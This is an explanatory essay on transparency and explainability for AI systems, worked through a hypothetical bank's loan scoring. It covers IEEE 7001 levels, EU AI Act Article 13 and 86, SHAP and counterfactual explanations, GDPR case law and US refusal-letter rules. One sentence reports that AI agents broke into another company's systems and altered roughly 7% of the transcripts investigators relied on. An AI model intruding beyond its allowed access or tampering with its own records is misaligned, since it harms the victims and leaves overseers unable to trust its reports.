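Suppose the bank replaces its model with a scorecard of twelve questions and publishes the points and the cut-off on its website. People can understand the scorecard, and the bank has disclosed it, so an applicant can add up her own score before applying. She still can't tell why renting lowers her score by thirty points, or whether the scorecard predicts repayment, unless the bank also publishes how its analysts built and tested it.

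Now the bank takes the page down, perhaps because applicants had started to tailor their answers. The scorecard is as interpretable as before, but the applicant can no longer see it, and further research on interpretability would not help her. The bank could still show the scorecard to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could read it in an afternoon.

Even the best-documented large language models are poorly understood. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's interpretability research, calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic nevertheless publishes system cards, which describe a system's uses, limits, tests and safeguards. A bank that built a loan assistant on such a model could record every input and output, publish error rates and give each applicant the name of someone who can overrule it, but it could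 not be sure why the model gave a particular answer.

In the worst case, a supplier sells the bank a large network that the supplier's own engineers don't understand, and provides no test results or records. When a refusal looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the model, the credit agency's data or the cut-off. Documentation is the quicker remedy, since the bank can start keeping logs with the next application, while reverse engineering the network might take years and still fail. Switching to a readable model would help with both problems, if the bank can find one that performs well enough.

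### When "transparency" means something technical

Poretschkin and colleagues use "transparency" mainly for technical matters. Their transparency dimension covers whether users and experts can understand how an application works, and whether someone can reproduce and justify its results. It extends beyond the application's internals to logs, documentation and whether an auditor could check them. Disclosing that an application is AI and informing users and affected people about its risks fall under a different dimension, autonomy and control.

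A bank could therefore do well on transparency in this catalogue even if its applicants did not know that software was scoring them. An assessor who completed the whole catalogue would notice the omission, but a customer who saw only the transparency result would not.

The grouping can also lead assessors to overlook auditability, because the catalogue lets them skip the whole transparency dimension if they rate an application's need for transparency as low. Its example of a low rating is a face recognition system that controls access to a building. A supervisor can correct a mistake by looking at the person, without knowing which facial features caused it. The system therefore doesn't need to explain the features, but that is a poor reason not to keep logs of who was turned away.

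The UK government's AI Security Institute uses "transparency" in yet another sense. Its *Technical primer* (2026), which it files under "Model Transparency", is about how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

### Is documentation without understanding hollow?

Critics of documentation can argue that it describes only what a system has done so far. Without some understanding of the mechanism, nobody can say whether good results will continue in untested situations, and any reason given for a decision is partly a guess. Creel gives this some support, noting that on several leading accounts of scientific explanation, observing the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system isn't enough to explain it. Records can also be unreliable when the system itself writes them. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in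 July 2026, outside investigators worked from transcripts rather than the model's internals, according to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The investigators found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

Others argue that accountability rarely depends on a model's internal workings. Most of what can go wrong at the bank, such as a stale credit record, a badly chosen cut-off or a missing right of appeal, lies outside the model. The Italian authority let ChatGPT return after changes to the service, without any account of how the network worked. People also hold loan officers responsible without examining their brains, although an officer can be questioned and risks their career by lying.

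For lending, and for most disputes that reach a regulator today, this second view is more convincing. An applicant who proves that the bank used someone else's repayment history doesn't need to know how the model processed it. The critics have a better case with agents that act on their own in unfamiliar situations, particularly if the agents' written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what they do. But the tools for reading internals are weakest on those systems, so requiring that a system be understood before anyone may publish a document about it would mostly prevent publication.

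How useful a document about an AI system is depends on what the supplier claims in it. An auditor can check the claim "We tested the system on 40,000 past applications and it wrongly refused 6% of good borrowers" without examining the model's inner workings. But a supplier that doesn't understand its model has little basis for claiming "The system will treat all applicants fairly", because that is a promise about cases nobody has seen.

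## Who needs to know what about how a system functions?

People in different roles need different information about how an AI system functions. The engineering standard IEEE 7001 turns those needs into levels that an assessor can check. Winfield and colleagues described a draft of it in 2021, and IEEE (2022) published the final version in March.

### Levels that someone can test

The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders:

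- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, which also helps them predict what it will do next.
- The general public and bystanders need to recognise an autonomous system when they meet one, and to know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker checked that the system works correctly and suits its purpose.
- Accident investigators need a record of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions.
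- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may ask how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that anyone can achieve. Every level above 0 is a requirement, and the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably meets it. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already offer. They made the higher levels progressively harder, and some called for techniques that researchers were still developing. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

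| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | a log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions |
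| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if …?" | the reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | not defined | tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) report in *Mind The Gap* that a slightly later draft filled the empty place with a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

A robot that meets level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the users' levels don't build on each other, so a maker may offer the simulation without the manual. Moving from level 2 to level 4 lets investigators learn why something happened as well as what happened. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why.

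A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. The bank's software could therefore comply by coming with a manual, even if no investigator could reconstruct a refusal. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and they want makers to report the level for every group. They leave how high a system should score to a separate assessment of the harm it could do.

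### Comparing a plan with a product

The standard can be used before a system is built, to specify the levels it should reach, or afterwards, to assess the levels it does reach. One worked example in Winfield and colleagues is a specification by nextVac, a fictional robot vacuum cleaner company that wants to start selling to hospitals and care homes. The example ends before the company builds the system, so the assessment in the last column here is invented.

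| Group | Specified level | What nextVac requires | Assessed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | a manual and an interactive visual guide | 1 and 2 |
| Public | 2 | lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, and public information about the data it stores | 2 |
| Certifiers | 3 | safety certification, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it | 3 |
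| Investigators | 3 | a log that includes high-level decisions | 2 |
| Lawyers | 4 | quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails | 4 |

In this version the finished robot logs its sensor readings, commands and movements but not its decisions. If it runs into a patient in a corridor, an investigator can establish that the sensors detected something and the wheels kept turning, but not whether the software failed to treat the patient as an obstacle or judged that there was room to pass. The comparison reveals this gap before an accident, so nextVac can add the missing records or justify the lower level. Full compliance may be difficult because in 2021 there was no standard log format for robots in general.

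nextVac also has to write down why it doesn't aim higher. It skips levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. If a later update lets the robot learn its own routes, anyone who reads the specification can see that this reason no longer holds.

It is less certain whether two assessors would agree on a level. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems, and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. They showed each interviewee one of the first three user levels and one scenario adapted from the standard, either content moderation on a video site or credit scoring at a loan company. Four considered the level appropriate for the scenario, eleven considered it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. One software engineer with 30 years' experience said he couldn't tell whether a system had met level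 1, because the requirement didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know. This is a problem for a standard whose main attraction is that people can test against it. The interviewees worked mostly in Europe, many of them at small companies, and the researchers didn't ask any loan applicants about the levels.

Winfield and colleagues intended IEEE 7001 as an umbrella standard, with more precise standards to follow for fields such as healthcare and vehicles. Those standards would answer much of the engineer's complaint, but IEEE lists no active projects by the IEEE 7001 working group.

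*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds other omissions in the draft's example of an AI system for medical diagnosis. The example gives clinicians an interactive account of how the system works and lets them ask "why?" and "what if?", but it doesn't require the system to indicate how confident it is, and it doesn't give clinicians a way to check that an explanation matches the system's actual reason.

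### What a description of function contains

IEEE 7001 mostly covers the form in which information reaches people, such as a manual, a log, or a function that answers questions. It gives suppliers less guidance on what to put in the manual. A useful description of how a system functions covers its intended purpose, the uses its maker excludes, its inputs and outputs, how well it performs, when it is known to fail, and where a person has to supervise it.

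Article 13 of the EU AI Act is a good legal model for such a description. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The table compares the European Commission's *Article 13* with what the bank's supplier might write.

| Content | What Article 13 requires | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
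| Intended purpose | a statement of it | scores applications for personal loans of up to €20,000 |
| Excluded uses | no separate heading, but the provider must describe risks from foreseeable misuse | not for mortgages, business loans or hiring |
| Inputs and outputs | specifications for input data "when appropriate"; help with interpreting outputs "where applicable" | needs a credit record less than 30 days old; returns a score from 0 to 1,000 |
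| Performance | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the accuracy metrics; results for particular groups "when appropriate" | wrongly refuses 6.5% of good borrowers at a cut-off of 600 |
| Known failures | circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | less reliable for people with under a year of credit history |
| Human oversight | the oversight measures, including technical help with interpreting outputs | a loan officer should review scores from 580 to 620 |

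The instructions must also include the provider's contact details, the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and maintenance, any changes the provider has already planned, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

The performance entry includes the cut-off because the error rate depends on it. If the bank raises the cut-off to 650, it will refuse more people who would have repaid, and the supplier's 6.5% rate will no longer apply to the bank's system. The supplier can publish rates for several cut-offs, but only the bank knows which one it uses.

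Article 13 has two weaknesses from the applicant's point of view. The instructions it requires are for the deployer, which here is the bank, so she may never see them. The phrase "when appropriate" also makes it arguable whether the supplier has to report results for different groups at all. The supplier decides this first, and it has little incentive to publish an embarrassing number.

Providers don't have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (including credit scoring), and on 2 August 2028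 for AI inside products that EU safety legislation regulates.

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that too much information about a system can overload readers and reduce their trust, while too little can leave them dissatisfied.

A maker may not know all of its system's weaknesses either. Mei and colleagues suggest asking users for feedback on failures. At the bank, loan officers could write a short note whenever they overrule the software, and the supplier could use those notes to extend its list of known failures.

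### How an average hides a group

The supplier's figure of 6.5% could be accurate and still mislead a reader. Take 1,000 creditworthy applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B:

| Group | Creditworthy applicants | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

A creditworthy person in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The overall rate obscures this because it weights each group by its size: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Even if the system wrongly refused half of group B, the overall rate would be only 9.5%.

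An average can also improve while one group's error rate rises. Suppose an update lowers the rate for group A to 4% and raises it for group B to 25%. The system now wrongly refuses 36 people from A and 25 from B, 61 in total, so the supplier can truthfully announce that errors have fallen from 6.5% to 6.1%.

People also care about different errors. Wrongful refusals harm applicants most, while the bank loses more when it lends to people who don't repay. A bank that looks only at its losses could be satisfied with a system that refuses many good borrowers, and a single accuracy figure would combine the two errors. A regulator checking for discrimination needs both error rates for each group.

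Breaking the results down into small groups produces unreliable rates. With 20 wrongful refusals among 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from about 13% to 29%, which is still clearly above group A's interval of about 4% to 7%. But if the supplier looked at only ten people, say the members of group B over 60, and found two wrongful refusals, the interval would run from about 6% to 51%. A supplier should therefore publish the number of people behind each rate. The example also assumes that somebody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, and the bank's records can't show this.

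### When nobody can list the uses

An error rate has to be measured on a defined set of cases. "Wrongly refuses 6.5% of good borrowers" makes sense because everyone knows what a loan application is, and the supplier can collect thousands of them for a test. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of cases. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes generative AI as a medical, educational, creative and professional tool with an effectively unbounded range of users and contexts. A loan officer might use the same chatbot to summarise an application and to interpret a foreign payslip, and its developer may have tested it on neither task. The developer can publish benchmark scores, but the bank can't use them to work out how often the chatbot misreads payslips.

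A bank that builds a loan assistant on a general-purpose model can make the system's function easier to describe by narrowing its use. It can state a purpose, exclude other uses and test the assistant on its own past loan applications. The bank then takes over much of the work of describing the system from the model's developer. It knows the task but may know very little about the model.

The bank would probably also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Two products with the same model can behave quite differently because of their system prompts, which users often can't see. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on these prompts, 67.9% of participants definitely wanted some transparency about them, 21.1% said it depended on the situation and 11% didn't want any. Those who said it depended often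 mentioned sensitive tasks, such as legal, medical or financial advice. Some wanted to see the prompt when the AI refused a harmless request.

It is even harder to describe the function of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and choose which tools to use. What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions and, in a multi-agent system, on the other agents. Suppose the bank uses one agent to read an applicant's documents, a second to check her income and a third to draft a decision. If each is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, all three will be right in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The real figure could be higher or lower, because one agent may correct another's mistake or build on it. The bank can't work this out from separate descriptions of the agents, so it has to test them together.

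In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what transparency meant to them. Each had developed a multi-agent tool or prototype for use in their own work. Eight held technical roles, and five held roles such as product management and design.

The interviewees disagreed about who transparency was for. One thought it was too early to offer much of it to ordinary users, because developers first had to see a system's inner workings to find bugs. Others worried about users who didn't know a tool's limits, and one remarked that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. To investigate unexpected behaviour, some wanted an audit log of the information agents had fetched, the tools they had picked and how they had interacted. Another wanted to know what information an agent had at every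 moment, because corrupted information could get in.

The catch-22 in the title came from an interviewee who considered transparency crucial for long-term trust but found that prospective customers first wanted proof that a system worked at all. Another interviewee said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it is too late to start logging, because nobody can record the failed run afterwards.

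Naik and colleagues group information needs into those of developers, users and governance, and warn that meeting one set of needs can harm another. For example, a full trace of messages between agents may overwhelm a user, but a simple summary may omit what a compliance officer has to check. The study is small, and its evidence about ordinary users is second-hand because the researchers interviewed only people who build these systems.

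### What users and affected people ask for

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) put the question to 24 people with little or no experience of AI, interviewing each in German about one of two systems. The first was an algorithm that the Austrian public employment agency commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, but never put into live use. The second was a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each could question the interviewer for half an hour, then had to vote on whether to adopt the system.

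The researchers compared the participants' questions with an existing list that came from AI developers and designers. The list already included most of the questions about data and technical specifications, such as what mistakes the system was likely to make, but none of the questions about the system's context and use. Those missing questions were about why an organisation wanted to deploy the system, what the consequences would be, who was responsible, how someone could misuse it and how it would handle a particular case. The employment algorithm was a logistic regression, one of the more readable types of model, so unusual obscurity doesn't explain why people asked these questions.

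Participants who saw high risks wanted to know about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated. Eleven of twelve participants voted to accept the wristband, but only five of twelve voted to accept the employment algorithm. A supplier that followed Article 13 closely would answer many of the questions about operation, but it would have no obvious place to explain why the employment agency wanted to score people.

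The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but that confidence doesn't show that they understood the system. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. An applicant who says the bank's explanation was clear may therefore still be wrong about what the system does.

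A broader and more recent survey by Smith and colleagues covered 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The three groups gave similar average ratings to the importance of 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, usage limits and independent audits. But users reported that 47% of these features were available in a tool they used, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers.

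These figures measure what people noticed. Of the 400 respondents, 121 couldn't say whether independent audits were available, and the percentages leave out such answers. Some features may have existed where users never looked, in which case a supplier should make them easier to find rather than write another document. The importance ratings aren't very informative either, because respondents rated every feature as important and could do so without giving anything up.

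When survey respondents could choose only three features, 12% of users picked information about the system's appropriate and inappropriate uses for an everyday, low-stakes question, while 44% of the same group picked it for a health question. Builders choosing between models, rather than judging an answer, were more likely to want information such as evaluations, training data and audits. A person's role therefore predicts only part of what they need to know, and a chatbot could reasonably show its limits more prominently when someone asks about a loan than when they ask for a recipe.

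Confidence indicators had one of the largest gaps between importance and availability in all three groups. Builders could add them fairly easily, and one of Naik and colleagues' interviewees had already tried showing users a model's estimate of its own confidence. But a confidence score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers the system marks as 80% certain are right. Developers who add confidence scores should publish calibration results with them, preferably for the kinds of question users ask.

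## How can a single decision be explained?

An applicant who doesn't get a loan may want to know what lowered her score, and she may also want to know what would have got her the loan. Feature attribution answers the former question and counterfactual explanation answers the latter. They are easiest to compare on a formula that anyone can work out by hand, so suppose the bank scores applicants like this:

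Score = 20 + 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores 30 or more. The applicant earns 40 and owes 20, so she scores 20 + 16 − 10 = 26 and the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns 50, owes 10 and scores 20 + 20 − 5 = 35.

### What lowered the score

Feature attribution divides the gap between one output and a reference point among the inputs. With the average applicant as the reference point, the gap is 26 − 35 = −9, and the task is to decide how much of it is due to income and how much to debt.

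A common way of doing this uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

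In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the average applicant's values. The sum runs over every possible S.

The calculation starts with the average applicant, switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, and measures how much the score changes when input i switches. That change may depend on which inputs have already switched, so the calculation averages it over every possible order. The factorials in the formula count the orders.

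With two inputs there are only four scores to work out:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| average (50) | average (10) | 35 |
| applicant's (40) | average (10) | 31 |
| average (50) | applicant's (20) | 30 |
| applicant's (40) | applicant's (20) | 26 |

Switching income first moves the score from 35 to 31, and switching it second moves the score from 30 to 26. Income's share is ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−4) = −4. Switching debt moves the score from 35 to 30 or from 31 to 26, so its share is ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−5) = −5. The two shares add up to −9, the full difference between 35 and 26.

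The order made no difference here because the formula adds a term for income and a term for debt. With a formula like this, each contribution can be calculated directly by multiplying the weight by the applicant's difference from the average, which gives 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4 for income and −0.5 × (20 − 10) = −5 for debt.

Shapley values always add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score. An input that never affects the score gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Some combinations also describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's scores for them may not mean much.

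### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because a company can offer such an explanation without revealing how its model works.

The applicant was 4 points short. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.4 points, so earning 10 thousand more (4 / 0.4), for an income of 50 thousand, would have been enough. Each thousand less debt adds 0.5 points, so owing 8 thousand less (4 / 0.5), for a debt of 12 thousand, would also have been enough. So would a combination, such as 5 thousand more income and 4 thousand less debt.

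Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one measures size. In euros, reducing debt by 8 is a smaller change than raising income by 10. But if incomes among applicants typically vary by 20 and debts by only 5, the income change is smaller relative to the usual variation. Neither measure reflects what she can do. She might be able to pay off a car loan early but have no prospect of a raise, so a bank that wants to be useful should offer several options and leave out impossible ones, such as being older.

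A counterfactual also describes the system as it was on the day of the decision. If the applicant spends a year reducing her debt to 12 and the bank raises its cut-off in the meantime, she may be refused again, even though the explanation was correct when she received it.

### Why the answers differ

The attribution ranks debt first, at −5 against −4. The applicant might reasonably conclude that she should pay off 5 of her debt and apply again. Her score would then be 28.5, and the bank would turn her down again. The attribution correctly compared her with the average applicant, who scores 35, but she needed only 30.

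The calculation never uses the cut-off. If the bank raised it to 34, the shares would still be −4 and −5, but she would need 20 more income or 16 less debt. A counterfactual does not show how she compares with other people or which inputs matter most across the bank's customers.

A counterfactual is usually more helpful than an attribution to an applicant who wants to reapply. Either can help an applicant who suspects a mistake. If the letter mentions debts of 20 and she owes only 12, she knows what to dispute. An auditor checking whether the model relies heavily on a questionable input would learn more from attributions for thousands of applicants. Neither method shows why the bank gives debt a weight of 0.5, or whether people with more debt repay less often.

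### When methods disagree

Even with this simple formula, the main reason for the refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 20, which gives them a score of 30. Compared with them, the applicant loses 4 points on income and none on debt. Income is now the only reason for the refusal, whereas debt was the main reason when the applicant was compared with all applicants.

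The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of US rules on credit refusal letters, describes two acceptable ways for a lender to select the reasons it gives. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Two banks using the same scoring formula could therefore refuse the same person for different stated reasons and both comply with the rules.

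Complex models add another source of disagreement, because their inputs interact. Take a rule under which everyone scores 35, except that the score drops by 9 if income is below 45 and debt is above 15. The applicant meets both conditions and scores 26, as before. Four reasonable methods give these results:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the average applicant and switch one input to the applicant's value | 0 | 0 |
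| Start from the applicant and switch one input back to the average | −9 | −9 |
| Shapley value | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Change each of the applicant's inputs very slightly | 0 | 0 |

All of these results are arithmetically correct. The top row has zeros because neither low income nor high debt does harm on its own. When both are present, removing either restores the full 9 points. The Shapley value averages these two results. The last method shows no effect because an income of 41 is no better than one of 40. A counterfactual search would find that raising income by 5 or reducing debt by 5 reverses the decision, which is probably what the applicant would most like to know.

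Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most for the same prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. Practitioners tended to resolve them by rules of thumb, such as trusting whichever method they knew best.

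A bank can't solve this problem by buying better software, because the methods measure slightly different things. It can choose a method and a reference group before seeing the results, record both, and use them for every applicant. Otherwise it could pick whichever explanation looked best for each refusal. It can also test an explanation by changing the input that supposedly mattered and running the application again.

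### What EU law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the consequences of those decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

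The case began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and the agency replied that its method was a trade secret. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

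CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but the body responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had sent her nothing new. She went to court again, and an expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

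The CJEU ruled that people are entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies, because most people couldn't use them. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used, and a company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

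That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could write: "We used your income of €40,000 and your debts of €20,000. We would have approved your application if your income had been €50,000 or your debts €12,000." This would probably serve the applicant better than the formula, although many people could follow a formula this short. If the model used a hundred inputs, these two sentences would not be enough, because she wouldn't learn what other data about her it had used. The judgment also leaves it to the national court to decide whether such an explanation suffices in a given case, so a counterfactual doesn't guarantee compliance.

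If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

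The agency's account of CK's score appeared to be untrue, a problem she couldn't have solved alone. This arrangement helps because a court can compare the agency's explanation with the real calculation, even if she never sees the calculation. But the process is slow, and few people would go to the trouble. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision about her phone contract and the judgment.

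The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA widened that category. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency can then owe an explanation even though it didn't refuse anyone. It's less clear whether the right applies when a loan officer at the bank reviews a score near the cut-off. The decision is arguably still automated if the officer approves whatever the software recommends without weighing the application, and the applicant can't tell whether that happened.

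These rules could change. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a second Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which would cover many decisions that involve a loan officer because the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence for the bank's automatic refusals.

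Annex III lists credit scoring, except for systems that detect financial fraud. It is less clear whether an applicant can use the right today, because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but didn't mention Article 86.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act from that date, with listed exceptions. One exception covers the postponed rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but none covers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 86* gave the same starting date before the amendment, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

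In practice it may be of little use for now, for two reasons:

- The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system in the legal sense. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature would have postponed the article if it had wanted to.
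- Article 111(2) makes it harder to reach older systems. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's system has no such deadline.

The second obstacle is more serious because, on a plain reading, a scoring system that the bank installed in 2025 and never substantially redesigned could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. An applicant who wants an explanation in December 2026 should rely on the GDPR where she can, and cite Article 86 only as an additional argument.

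### Refusal letters in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to send the applicant an adverse action notice that states the specific reasons or tells her she has a right to ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule, under which it isn't enough to write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

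According to the CFPB interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If it denied the loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the notice must include that reason, even if she can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

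The interpretation also covers systems that combine software and people, like the bank's. If the software refuses an application, the reasons given must come from the scored factors. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's review. This avoids the European difficulty of determining whether a decision was solely automated.

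However, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". In the loan example, a letter that listed "debt" and "income" could comply without any numbers. The applicant would learn roughly which factors the attribution identifies, but not how much each one counted or how close she came to approval.

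The rule is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the rule applies to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal accurately. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use AI to pick reasons from the checklist in its sample forms only if those reasons were specific and accurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

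The withdrawal has a limited effect because the official interpretation, which the bureau hasn't withdrawn, already requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't identify the real reasons still can't write a lawful letter, although it may now worry less about getting caught.

In April 2026 the CFPB also rewrote other parts of Regulation B, but left the requirements for adverse action notices unchanged. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the new rule no longer recognises claims about practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July, and a lawsuit seeks to overturn it.

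An accurate explanation of a decision can conceal an unfair reason for it. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A credit denial notice that cited "employment history" could be true, but the applicant would have no way of knowing whether that factor stood in for her ethnicity.

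Some states go further than the federal rules. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A Colorado applicant whose file contains someone else's debts would then have a good chance of discovering the error.

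### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models seem to make explaining a decision much easier. If the bank used one to assess applications, the loan officer could ask why it recommended a refusal, and it would answer in fluent sentences. Many models also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the bank could keep this text as a record of the decision.

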